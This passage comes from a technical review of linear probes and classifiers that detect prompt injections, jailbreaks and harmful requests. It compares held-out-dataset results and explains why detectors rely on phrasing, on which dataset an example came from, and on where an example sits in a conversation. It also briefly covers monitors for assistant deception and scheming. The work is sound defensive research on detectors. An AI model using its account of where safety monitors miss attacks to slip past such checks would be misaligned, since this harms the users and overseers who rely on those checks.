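| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

When Enron was held out, the share of ordinary office emails wrongly flagged rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. Without Enron, the emails left in training come from LLMail and BIPIA, and most of them contain planted instructions. The Office fold of the toy corpus shows the same effect on a smaller scale.

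Deepset and SafeGuard both have small gaps, but for different reasons. The probe does well on SafeGuard with or without it in training. It does poorly on Deepset even when Deepset is in the training data, so holding it out has less room to lower the score. Deepset's official test set also has only 116 examples, so chance alone could easily produce or hide a difference of 2.5 points.

The two columns are based on different examples. Mosscap's official test set, for instance, has 27,728 prompts, while the LODO figure comes from the 10,114 Mosscap prompts in the corpus. This probably matters little for the large datasets because the examples have the same source, but the comparison is less controlled than the one described in the first section, where the test examples stay fixed and only the training data changes.

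Single-class datasets do not explain the gap. When Fomin kept only the datasets with both classes, and left out BIPIA because it is 95% malicious, the gap in accuracy was 12.5 points.

Differences in labeling may explain part of it. HiddenLayer, a company that makes a prompt-injection detector, reviewed several of the same datasets in *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* (2025). In Jayavibhav, "benign" means that a prompt contains no injection, though some of these prompts may still provoke toxic output. Elsewhere in Fomin's corpus, a direct request for harmful content counts as malicious. A probe that learned this rule from AdvBench and HarmBench would produce false positives when applying it to Jayavibhav. HiddenLayer also found that Jayavibhav contains a limited range of injection techniques, which would make the dataset easier for a probe trained on part of it.

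Fomin counts every Mosscap prompt as malicious, but HiddenLayer describes the dataset as an unlabelled mixture of malicious and benign prompts from a hacking contest. Some of the 20.6% that the probe trained without Mosscap "missed" may therefore be harmless. The probe trained with Mosscap flags 99.5% of the prompts, so it has probably learned to recognise their shared system prompt as well as the attacks.

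### Uneven results within one kind of attack

The probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but 42.8% of those in HarmBench, so an average for harmful requests would not describe its performance on either dataset.

Their contents differ more than the shared category suggests. *HarmBench* (2024), the paper behind the dataset, divides requests into standard ones, contextual ones that come with background material, and ones for copyrighted text. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) counts 200 standard, 100 contextual and 100 copyright prompts, and traces the standard ones to older collections of harmful requests. The contextual and copyright prompts have no obvious counterpart in AdvBench, and many definitions of an attack would exclude a request for song lyrics.

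The probe's recall on HarmBench depends partly on where it reads the activations. The main probe reads them at the end of the user's message and catches 42.8% of the prompts, or about 171, which could all be among the 200 standard prompts. When Fomin moved the probe to the last token of the full prompt, after the markers that open the model's reply, recall rose to 65%, or 260 prompts, at least 60 of which must be contextual or copyright requests. The model evidently contains the information needed to flag many of the prompts that the main probe misses.

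Results on InjecAgent vary even more. With the dataset held out, the probe caught 98.9% of its attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen-3.5-2B. On Llama-3.3-70B, it caught 28.7% at layer 50 and 64.8% at layer 79. A developer who had tested only Llama-3.1-8B would have concluded that the probe catches nearly all injections in tool outputs.

Each InjecAgent example is a conversation in which a user makes an ordinary request, the model calls a tool, and the tool's output contains the attacker's instruction. All the examples are malicious, and none of the benign datasets in Fomin's corpus consists of tool conversations. High recall could therefore mean that the probe detects planted instructions, or only that it classifies this unfamiliar format as malicious. A probe on another language model could classify the same format as benign, and its recall would then be zero.

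*Latent Undertow* (2026), a later study mainly about the effect of typos on probes, supports this explanation. It repeated LODO on 29 datasets with Llama-3.1-8B. One of the added datasets, APIGen-MT, contains harmless conversations in which a model uses tools over several turns. Each of the five probe designs flagged more than 97% of these conversations, even though another dataset of harmless tool use remained in the training data. InjecAgent's 98.9% can count as evidence of detection only alongside a matching false-positive rate on harmless tool conversations.

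In *Latent Undertow*, accuracy depended much less on the probe design than on which dataset was held out. Overall accuracy ranged from 77.5% to 82.1% across the five probe designs, while the standard deviation between held-out datasets was 25 to 30 percentage points for each design.

### Holding out whole categories

AdvBench and HarmBench are the only datasets in Fomin's corpus made up of direct harmful requests, so each stays in training while the other is tested. To see how much such relatives help, Fomin also held out whole categories: harmful requests, jailbreaks, indirect injections and benign text. Accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, while the other categories changed little. (The individual datasets imply a starting figure of 69.9% rather than 71.1%, but the discrepancy is small beside a drop of 26.5 points.)

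Much of that drop must come from AdvBench. If the category figure counts each example once, the probe caught about 410 of the 920 harmful requests. Had its recall on HarmBench stayed at 42.8%, its recall on AdvBench would have fallen from 90.8% to 46%. Even if it had missed every HarmBench prompt, its recall on AdvBench would have fallen to 79%. Both the AdvBench fold and the category fold hold out AdvBench, but only the AdvBench fold trains on HarmBench's 400 prompts. Those prompts make up less than 0.4% of the training data, yet the probe's recall on AdvBench depends heavily on them.

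Over the whole corpus, holding out categories lowered accuracy by 2.6 points and pooled AUC by 2.8 points compared with LODO. The drop in accuracy amounts to about 2,700 more errors, of which harmful requests contribute only about 240, so most of the overall loss comes from small declines in the large categories. These declines were consistent. Fomin compared 16 datasets with a sign test, which uses only the direction of each change, and got p < 0.001, so at least 15 of the 16 must have moved in the same direction.

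For attacks other than harmful requests, related datasets may matter more than the category folds suggest, because those folds don't fully withhold the attacks. When Fomin removes the jailbreak category, the four mixed datasets stay in training, so the probe still trains on some jailbreaks. HiddenLayer describes the roughly 2,000 attacks in Qualifire as a mixture of injections and role-play jailbreaks. Direct harmful requests are probably rarer in the mixed datasets, which would help explain why performance collapsed only on that category.

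The datasets in the other categories may also have little in common. BIPIA plants instructions in code and tables, InjecAgent in tool outputs, and LLMail in emails. If training on LLMail barely improves a probe's performance on BIPIA, then removing both from the training data lowers that performance little more than removing BIPIA alone.

The categories are open to dispute. Fomin classifies Yanismiraoui under jailbreaks and Mosscap under extraction attacks, while *Latent Undertow* lists both as direct prompt injections. Moving them would change which datasets each category fold holds out.

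A developer who expects new datasets of familiar attacks should hold out datasets, and one who expects an unfamiliar kind of attack should hold out categories. Holding out categories requires a label for each prompt in the mixed datasets, so that the tester can remove the jailbreaks in Qualifire as well as those in WildJailbreak. Running both tests is useful because the difference between their results measures how much the related datasets helped. That difference is 26.5 points for harmful requests, larger than any of the six gaps between familiar and held-out data.

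### Where to read the activations

Fomin chose the probe's layer and token for each language model by comparing overall LODO accuracy, so the held-out datasets influenced the design of the probes they were supposed to test.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this "oracle" selection. They consider it invalid for benchmarking, since a real user has no labelled data from the new domain, and they ask researchers to disclose it. Fomin does so in the caption to the results for the four models. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, Fomin describes layer 31 in the main text as a default, chosen because it is the last layer and earlier studies often use it. Layer 27 had higher accuracy (82.3% against 81.8%), so Fomin did not simply report the best result for that model.

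Choosing by LODO accuracy tends to raise the LODO score and so to shrink its distance from cross-validation. The finding that cross-validation is too optimistic is therefore safe. The LODO scores are less reliable as forecasts for a new dataset, because the choice of layer and token can matter a great deal:

| Layer and token | Overall | BIPIA | LLMail | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 31, end of user's message | 81.8% | 63.1% | 71.4% | 42.8% |
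| Layer 31, last token of prompt | 78.9% | 63.3% | 29.1% | 65.0% |
| Layer 27, end of user's message | 82.3% | 59.9% | 84.0% | 44.8% |
| Layer 27, last token of prompt | 76.5% | 49.8% | 24.1% | 65.0% |
| Layer 25, end of user's message | 74.2% | 14.2% | 72.1% | 44.5% |

Fomin also tried layers 23 and 19, which did worse overall. The ranking of the layers depends largely on BIPIA. Layer 31 beats layer 25 by 7.6 points overall, but about 7 of those points come from BIPIA, so the two layers would score almost the same on a corpus without it.

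A fairer procedure would choose the layer and token for each fold without using the held-out dataset. Fomin's published accuracies allow a rough version of this. Suppose a developer without access to LLMail picks the setting that does best on the other 16 datasets. They would choose layer 31 at the last token of the prompt, which has 84.1% accuracy on those datasets, against 82.9% for the setting Fomin used. Giving the 16 datasets equal weight leads to the same choice. On LLMail, the developer's setting catches only 29.1% of attacks, while Fomin's catches 71.4%.

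For every other held-out dataset, the same rule (counting each example once) picks layer 27 at the end of the user's message. Combining the 17 results gives an accuracy of about 77%, almost 5 points below the reported 81.8%. Nearly all of the difference comes from LLMail. The 77% figure is approximate because the probes tested on the other 16 datasets had LLMail in their training data. An exact test would require training a probe for every pair of excluded datasets and every setting, or 952 probes for 17 datasets and seven settings. Fomin notes that LODO could be impractical for classifiers that need compute-heavy fine-tuning, but a fold takes only minutes with logistic regression, so the exact test is feasible for these probes.

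### Related datasets and duplicates

Merging Gandalf into Mosscap was one possible judgement about what counts as a single dataset. BIPIA could be split into three datasets, for emails, code and tables. Holding out only the tables would probably make an easier fold, because attacks from the same collection would still be in training, embedded in emails and code. The category result also gives some reason to merge AdvBench and HarmBench.

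Datasets may also be merged because they are small. *Latent Undertow* marks a set of 25 scam scenarios for merging into AdvBench to keep the folds stable, although it classes the scams as indirect injections and AdvBench as harmful requests. Merging them avoids a fold with almost no data, but it hides how the probe performs on the scams, because they make up less than 5% of the combined set. It would be better to merge datasets because they share a source, template or goal, and to report results on tiny datasets as counts.

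Holding out a dataset does not remove near-duplicates of its prompts from the other datasets. If a prompt in AdvBench also appears in HarmBench, the HarmBench copy is still in training when AdvBench is the test set. Fomin audited the corpus for near-duplicates that appear in more than one dataset. Goehausen and Sousa take a stricter approach in their evaluation of Gate AI. They remove duplicates across datasets before holding each one out, according to *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of injection detectors on unfamiliar attacks.

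Many prompts would need copies elsewhere in training to change a fold's score much. Suppose 100 of AdvBench's 520 prompts had copies and the probe caught all 100. Its recall on the other 420 would be 88.6% (372 caught) instead of 90.8%. If half of AdvBench had copies, recall on the rest would be about 82%. Removing HarmBench altogether, by contrast, changed the score drastically, so the help from related data must come largely from prompts that are similar in kind but not copies. An audit for near-identical text would not find those.

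Duplicates within a dataset can raise the cross-validation score, because one copy may be in the training set and another in the test set. LODO avoids this by holding out both copies together. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found far more near-duplicates within safety datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench, than in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Part of the gap between the two methods may therefore come from repeated prompts, and removing repeats before running either test would show how much. AdvBench's 520 prompts also contain fewer than 520 separate requests, so its 90.8% is less precise than it would be with 520 distinct ones.

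Fomin acknowledges that the results depend on which datasets go into the corpus. If those datasets don't resemble the inputs a deployed system receives, LODO can underestimate or overestimate how well a classifier will perform. Fomin advises choosing datasets with distinct kinds of attack and formatting, and checking how easily a classifier can tell the datasets apart. Fomin also notes that the probe needs access to a model's activations, so a company that uses a closed model would have to run an open one beside it, or use the probe's results to train a text classifier. Another limit is that none of the remedies Fomin tried closed the gap.

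*Latent Undertow* used the same language model, layer and token, and a linear probe, but had 28 other datasets available for training in each fold. Accuracy on SafeGuard barely changed, from 96.7% to 97.5%. On Jayavibhav it rose from 69.1% to 76.7%, and on BIPIA it fell from 63.1% to 40.4%. The added datasets include several collections of harmless code, and a probe that learns from them to treat code as safe might miss instructions hidden in BIPIA's code examples. The training settings also differ, so the added datasets may not explain all of the change. Still, a dataset's held-out score depends on more than the dataset and the language model, and adding training data from other sources can lower it.

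## Why scores fall on an unseen dataset

A probe can do well on familiar data by learning how attacks are phrased, which words they contain or which dataset they came from. In a new dataset, those cues may be missing or misleading. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found strong signs that probes rely on phrasing and vocabulary. Fomin found that a model's activations reveal the source dataset almost perfectly, but did not show that this causes the fall in scores.

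### Phrasing and trigger words

Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one malicious dataset and one benign dataset, with at most 500 examples from each. They used seven language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters and read the last layer's activations at the last token of the prompt. Accuracy was above 98% on other examples from the same two datasets.

They then trained the probes on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and one of two collections of harmful prompts, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They tested the probes on datasets not used in training. Recall ranged from 0% to 31% on HarmBench and from 0.4% to 43% on AdvBench. The table shows the results for three of the models. Dolly contains benign prompts, so its column shows false positives.

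| Language model | Malicious training data | AdvBench caught | HarmBench caught | Dolly wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 41.7% | 29.0% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 15.2% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 16.7% | 13.0% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 0.4% | 0.5% | 5.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 21.7% | 16.5% | 20.8% |
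| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 1.2% | 0.0% | 10.2% |

These figures use one fixed threshold, and some of the missed attacks may have scored just below it, but a badly placed threshold can't fully explain the misses. In five of the 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of AdvBench's harmful ones. On Gemma-3-27B, for example, a tenth of the Dolly prompts scored higher than nearly all the AdvBench prompts.

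Grammar may be part of the reason. AdvBench mostly contains commands, and so does Alpaca, the benign training data. If the malicious training prompts are questions, a probe can learn that commands are harmless. This would also explain why training on ForbiddenQuestions gave the lower recall on all seven models.

To test the effect of phrasing, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original attacks flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless versions. GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of AdvBench prompts flagged fell from 79% to 4%. Across three models and both datasets, the probes flagged at most 18% of the reworded prompts. Both versions were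 harmless, so the probes must have been reacting to the phrasing.

The probes may still respond to harm as well as phrasing. Testing this would require harmful requests reworded in the same way, to see whether the probes still flag them. Every training prompt phrased like AdvBench was malicious, so the training data did not require the probes to separate phrasing from harm. Some of the harmless versions are also odd English, because GPT-4o was told to use similar-sounding substitutes, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money".

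The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a test set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. Changing the probe's design made little difference. Probes on the first, middle and last layers of three models all caught less than half of AdvBench, and so did probes on the base models, which had no safety training. Logistic regression and a small neural network also flagged the harmless versions of attacks.

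The language models themselves could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones when asked. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 99.8% of AdvBench and 99.5% of HarmBench as malicious, and every Alpaca and Dolly prompt as benign. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to use this understanding. But a model that can label a prompt correctly when asked may not have computed that label by the end of a prompt that doesn't ask for it. Its understanding also has limits, since in Fomin's tests the same model, used as a judge, caught 85.8% of harmful requests but only 7.1% of indirect injections.

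### Comparing probes with word counts

Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which predict the label from how often words and short phrases occur in each class. On familiar data, these were 84% to 100% accurate, mostly above 95%, so a probe's high accuracy there is poor evidence that it detects more than words and phrases. But two classifiers can get similar scores on familiar data for different reasons, so comparing them on unfamiliar data is more informative.

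Two later studies made that comparison. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes on XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts share the same alarming words. It tested them on types of prompt held out from training, and then on OR-Bench, where the probes had to separate toxic prompts from harmless ones that sound harmful. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) trained probes on AdvBench and Alpaca and tested them mainly on 70 pairs, each with a harmful and a legitimate request on the same topic and in a similar form.

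| Study | Test | AUC of probes | AUC of best text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsatsos | XSTest, unseen types of prompt | 0.878–0.931 | 0.728 |
| Tsatsos | OR-Bench | 0.669–0.840 | 0.640 |
| Schwarz | AdvBench against XSTest's safe prompts | 0.996–0.999 | 0.987 |
| Schwarz | Matched pairs | 0.701–0.860 | 0.567 |

The probes beat the text classifiers in every test, so they do pick up more than vocabulary. But the margin can be small: on OR-Bench, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B led by only 0.03, and the confidence intervals overlapped. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) found a larger margin when the task was instead to find harmful items that a safety classifier had missed. Probes on the classifier's internal state caught 29% to 81% of them, compared with 7% to 56% for a classifier that used text features.

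The drop on matched pairs came from the training data, not from missing information in the activations. New classifiers that Schwarz trained on some of the pairs reached AUCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on the others. Even a classifier based on words reached 0.955, so the difference between the harmful and legitimate requests was visible in the text. But a probe can separate AdvBench from Alpaca by topic alone, so training on those datasets doesn't force it to learn the difference between harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic.

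Thresholds transferred even less well than rankings. Thresholds that Tsatsos set to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Schwarz's thresholds, set to catch about 95% of AdvBench, caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in the matched pairs but also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

Schwarz's probes flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, while Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80%. A probe's sensitivity to alarming words therefore depends on how the tester trains it and sets its threshold. A low false-positive rate on XSTest is weak evidence of a low rate on other harmless prompts about dangerous topics.

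### Recognising the source dataset

Fomin trained a separate classifier on the same activations as the main probe to name the dataset each example came from. It was right 89.1% of the time in cross-validation, compared with 14% for always naming BIPIA, the largest dataset.

Accuracy rose to 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as many features, few of which are active at once. The autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, with about 47 active on a typical token. Researchers use these features because each is more likely than a single activation to correspond to a recognisable concept, such as role play or email formatting.

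In this corpus, an example's source is a strong predictor of its label. About 61% of the examples are in single-class datasets, and BIPIA and WildJailbreak are more than 90% malicious. A classifier that always predicted the more common label in an example's source dataset would be correct about 90% of the time, but it would have no basis for labeling examples from a new dataset.

But an office email differs from a trivia question in topic, length and vocabulary, and any useful representation of text will reflect this. The datasets would therefore be easy to tell apart even if the safety probe did not use which dataset an example came from. There are also possible shortcuts besides the source dataset. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found that probes also use an example's position in a conversation.

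### Features that depend on one dataset

To find out which features depend on particular datasets, Fomin compared the probe's weights with and without each one. Let wⱼ be the weight of feature j after training on all the datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight after training without dataset Dᵢ. The feature's coefficient retention is the smallest ratio between the two:

rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

Suppose there are three datasets: A contains attacks, B contains harmless office emails, and C is mixed. Two features might have these weights:

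| Feature | All data | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the model to ignore its instructions | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 / 2.0 = 0.90 |
| Contains an email header | −1.5 | −1.4 | −0.3 | −1.6 | −0.3 / −1.5 = 0.20 |

The first feature keeps at least 90% of its weight whichever dataset is left out. The email header counts as evidence of a benign input almost entirely because of dataset B, and it keeps only 20% of its weight when B is left out. If a feature's weight changes sign, the ratio of its new weight to its original weight is negative, and Fomin sets that ratio to zero.

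Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B (28%) and 22 on Gemma-3-27B (44%). These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, a cut-off of 0.3 gives 14% and 0.7 gives 56%.

Some shortcuts look like good attack detectors until the tester holds out a dataset. One feature was active far more often on attacks than on benign prompts, but kept only 3% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was held out. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were at least 1.5 times as likely to be active on malicious text as on benign text, and Fomin argues that a check based on this ratio alone would not have identified them as shortcuts. Only one of the 14, however, had a ratio of at least 2.

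Low retention also doesn't prove that a feature is spurious. Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama depend on Mosscap, which is almost the only source of password-extraction attempts in the corpus. A feature that detects requests for a password would lose most of its weight without Mosscap, even though such a request is legitimate evidence of an attack. A feature can also lose weight because another feature carries the same information and replaces it. Because retention is the minimum over all the datasets, a single large drop is enough to label a feature a shortcut. The measure identifies features that the probe learned mainly from one source, but a person still has to judge whether those features should apply to other datasets.

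### Whether shortcuts cause the gap

If the shortcuts caused the gap between cross-validation and LODO, removing them should raise the LODO score. Fomin removed the 14 shortcut features from the Llama probe, and its mean AUC on held-out mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866. AUC rose by 2.8 points on Deepset and fell by 2.4 on Jayavibhav. Fomin concludes that other features compensate for the removed ones, and does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

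The experiment is a weak test of shortcuts in general because it removed only 14 of them. At the same cut-off, about 86 of the 200 features with the largest weights (43%) count as shortcuts. More than 70 therefore remained, and some of these may carry the same information about the source as the 14 removed.

Fomin also tried removing information about each example's source dataset from the raw activations. A linear classifier needs at most 16 directions in activation space to tell 17 datasets apart. Fomin found these directions and projected them out, so the activations no longer varied along them. LODO accuracy fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by 0.02 points on average. The directions that identify the dataset evidently also help the probe recognise attacks in datasets it hasn't seen.

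The effect varied greatly between datasets, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on LLMail and falling by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Because LLMail is large, its gain added about 2 points to the overall figure, and accuracy across the other 16 datasets fell by about 4 points. Information about the source apparently hurt accuracy on LLMail and helped on most other data.

The safety probe's weights offer some support for the same conclusion. About 9% of the weight vector lies in the 16 directions, compared with 0.4% for random directions. Fomin describes this partial overlap as consistent with entanglement but not proof of it. The projection removes useful information along with any shortcuts, so it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from recognising the source.

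### Seven remedies

Fomin tested seven ways to make the probe less dependent on its training datasets, including the projection. All but one were tested on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Remedy | How it works | Change in overall LODO result (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | Learns a representation from which a second classifier struggles to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Subspace projection | Removes the 16 directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 |
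| Inverse-frequency weighting | Gives each dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
| Inverse-square-root weighting | Gives small datasets more weight, but less than equal weight | −0.5 |
| Category weighting | Balances the attack categories | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | Balances malicious and benign examples within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Removing shortcut features (Gemma-3-27B) | Sets the 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

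None of these methods comes close to closing the 8-point gap. Fomin did not tune them exhaustively, so better settings may exist. The overall changes are small, but changes on individual datasets can be large. Domain-adversarial training raised accuracy on BIPIA by 13 points and lowered it on Mosscap by 9. Removing shortcuts helped slightly on Gemma but not on Llama, so even the best result may not carry over to other models.

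The weighting methods change how much each training example counts, but they add no new ones. If all the ordinary office emails are benign and most other emails contain an attack, the probe is never trained on an attack in an office email, whatever the weights. Schwarz's matched pairs worked because they supplied the missing comparison, but a developer must know which comparison is missing to collect such pairs.

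A later attempt, *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), added a short instruction after the user's message telling the language model to classify the message as malicious or benign. The probe read the activations at the end of that instruction. David and Fomin held out each dataset in turn and computed an AUC for each of the nine that contain attacks, using the same pool of benign prompts every time. The mean AUC rose by 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B. On HarmBench, the AUC for Llama rose from 0.809 to 0.911.

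This fits the earlier finding that a model can recognise harmful requests when asked. But the instruction worked almost as well when it called the classes "A" and "B" and didn't mention harm, so most of the gain in AUC comes from the request to classify. The names mattered more at a strict threshold. On Llama, at a 1% false-positive rate, naming the real classes raised mean recall by 19.6 points, while using "A" and "B" lowered it by 8.4. David and Fomin present the method as a way to rank inputs better and do not claim that it closes the gap.

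### Training on more sources

Wang and colleagues' probes caught far fewer AdvBench prompts than Fomin's, even though both used Llama-3.1-8B and neither was trained on AdvBench. One likely reason is that Fomin trained on many more sources.

| | Wang and colleagues | Fomin |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious training data | Up to 500 prompts from one dataset | About 49,000 examples from 11 datasets |
| Benign training data | 500 Alpaca instructions | About 56,000 emails, instructions and other prompts |
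| Classifier | Support vector machine | Logistic regression |
| AdvBench recall | 15.2% or 41.7% | 90.8% |

Besides using a different number of sources, Fomin's probe had about 100 times as much data, a different classifier and more varied benign text. The benign text could matter a great deal if the probes trained on Alpaca learned to treat commands as harmless. Recall on HarmBench was also higher in Fomin's study (42.8% against 7.5% and 29.0%), but the test sets probably differ. Wang and colleagues' recall figures with HarmBench as the unseen dataset were all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests that they used 200 prompts where Fomin used 400.

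Much of the improvement on AdvBench may come from HarmBench, which stayed in training when Fomin held out AdvBench. The category test in the previous section suggests that recall on AdvBench could drop to about 46% without HarmBench. That is slightly above the 41.7% that Wang and colleagues got from a single malicious dataset. If so, the 400 closely related prompts in HarmBench may have improved recall more than 100,000 examples from other sources did.

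Training on more datasets can also lower accuracy on an unseen one. Fomin's probe was 9.9 points more accurate on LLMail when all the indirect injections were held out than when BIPIA and InjecAgent remained in training. All three datasets contain planted instructions, but what the probe learned from BIPIA and InjecAgent evidently made it less accurate on LLMail's emails.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, designed an experiment to isolate the effect of variety. Their classifiers read whole conversations and flag misconduct by the AI assistant, such as deceiving the user, as well as successful jailbreaks. They started with a training set that excluded seven kinds of failure. For each kind, they then compared two ways of using examples of the other six:

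- They trained one classifier on the original data and all six.
- They trained six classifiers, each on the original data and one of the six, and counted a failure as caught if any of them flagged it.

Both methods use the same examples, so a failure similar to the held-out one can help either method. If the single classifier does better, the benefit must come from learning about several kinds of failure together. The single classifier did much better on scheming and hidden tool use, but the two methods had similar recall on most other kinds. Feng and colleagues conclude that variety helps with some unfamiliar failures, but not reliably.

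The comparison may understate the benefit of using a single classifier. Each classifier had a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, so the six together could have flagged up to 6% of harmless conversations. Where recall was equal, the single classifier may have raised fewer false alarms.

For harmful requests and prompt injections, a similar experiment would fix the classifier, the benign data and the total number of training attacks, and vary only how many datasets those attacks come from. It should also report whether those datasets include a close relative of the test set, such as HarmBench when the test set is AdvBench.

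## Varying the attack and its surroundings separately

A classifier can pass a held-out test by relying on an irrelevant difference between attacks and benign examples if the held-out data has the same difference. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found such a difference in the usual test of probes for indirect prompt injection. Seven numbers about the position and length of a conversation separated attacks from benign examples with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98, although none of them came from the language model or described the content of the text.

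### A shortcut that holding out applications leaves in place

Kale and Vishwanath used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a bank, an office workspace, the chat service Slack and a travel-booking site. Each application has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and attacker tasks, such as sending money to the attacker. Each run has a user task and, unless it is a clean run, an attacker task hidden in something the agent will read. They collected about 23,000 runs for each of six open language models with 8 to 31 billion parameters.

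Their standard probe follows a method introduced in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It reads the model's activations just before each of the agent's actions. An example is malicious if the tool output the agent has just read contains an injection, and benign otherwise. All the examples come from attacked runs, so the benign ones are earlier or later moments in the same conversations. They differ from the malicious ones in timing and in how much text the agent has just read, as well as in whether an injection is present.

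To gauge those differences, Kale and Vishwanath trained a logistic regression on seven numbers. Four describe position: the step number, the number of messages so far, the number of tool outputs so far, and whether the latest message is a tool output. The other three are the lengths of the prompt, the latest tool output, and all tool outputs together.

| Test | AUC of the seven numbers | AUC of the standard probe |
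|---|---|---|
| Usual test, applications seen in training | 0.96–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Usual test, new applications | 0.91–0.96 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Attack against the same moment without the injection | 0.65–0.75 | 0.80–0.98 |

To test on new applications, they trained on two of the four and tested on the other two, for all six possible pairs. The tools, data and tasks in the test were all new, but the seven numbers still worked. In every application, AgentDojo places injections at predictable moments, and the injections usually make the tool output longer.

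Dong and colleagues had held out even more. They combined four applications, six attack templates (fixed wordings into which AgentDojo inserts the attacker's task) and four system prompts, which gave 92 usable combinations. They trained on eight of these, and their strictest test used 16 in which the application, template and system prompt were all new. AUC on that test ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 across eight language models, though they chose each model's layer by its score on the same test.

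They also used the gap between training AUC and strict-test AUC to measure how much a probe relies on shortcuts. The gap narrowed as they added training data, so they concluded that the probe relied less on shortcuts specific to the training set. That conclusion is reasonable, but the gap doesn't detect shortcuts that work in both sets, because those raise both AUCs.

The system prompt, one of the three held-out factors, may not have varied. Kale and Vishwanath report that the configuration file in the released code defines only one of the four system prompts, and that AgentDojo uses the default for the rest. If Dong and colleagues ran their experiments with the same file, the system prompts that were meant to be new were identical to the old one.

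An earlier study, Li, Fan and Zhuang's *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), tested probes on an agent that reads web pages. The probes had an AUC of 0.705 for injections in a page's text and 0.771 for injections in a tool's output. Four numbers about the step and the prompt's length gave an AUC of 1.000. One of the four was the difference in length between a prompt and its clean version, which is zero for every clean example and positive for every attack, so it separates the two perfectly. A deployed detector would have no clean version to compare against, so the 1.000 shows a flaw in the test, not a usable detector. Kale and Vishwanath's seven numbers don't require a clean version.

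### Five versions of the same moment

To remove the position cue, Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with other versions of the same moment. They built these versions from one AgentDojo template, a formatted block of text, because its clear boundaries let them replace the contents or strip the formatting.

| Test case | What the agent has just read | Should the probe flag it? |
|---|---|---|
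| Real attack | A tool output with the attacker's request in the formatted block | Yes |
| Plain-text attack | The same request without the formatting | Yes |
| Clean twin | The same moment in a clean run, with no injection | No |
| Harmless look-alike | The formatted block with a harmless notice inside | No |
| Harmless instruction | A plain sentence for a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop | No |

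A probe that flags the clean twin is reacting to the point in the conversation, since the injection is gone and nearly everything else is the same. Kale and Vishwanath checked that the rest of the prompt was the same by inserting the injections into clean runs on four models, and in 85% to 89% of pairs the result matched the attacked prompt token for token. A probe that flags the look-alike is reacting to the formatting, and a probe that misses the plain-text attack depends on that formatting to detect the attack.

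The harmless instruction tests a case that is largely missing from AgentDojo. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that AgentDojo and several other benchmarks contain malicious instructions and text without instructions, but hardly any instructions that fit the user's task, such as a grammar checker's advice that a writing agent use the active voice. A detector that flags every instruction would do well on those benchmarks but would also block the grammar checker's advice. Whether blocking that advice is a mistake depends partly on the definition of prompt injection. TaskTracker counts any instruction in retrieved text as a security problem, whereas Kale and Vishwanath count only instructions to do something the user did not request.

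### Training with matched negatives

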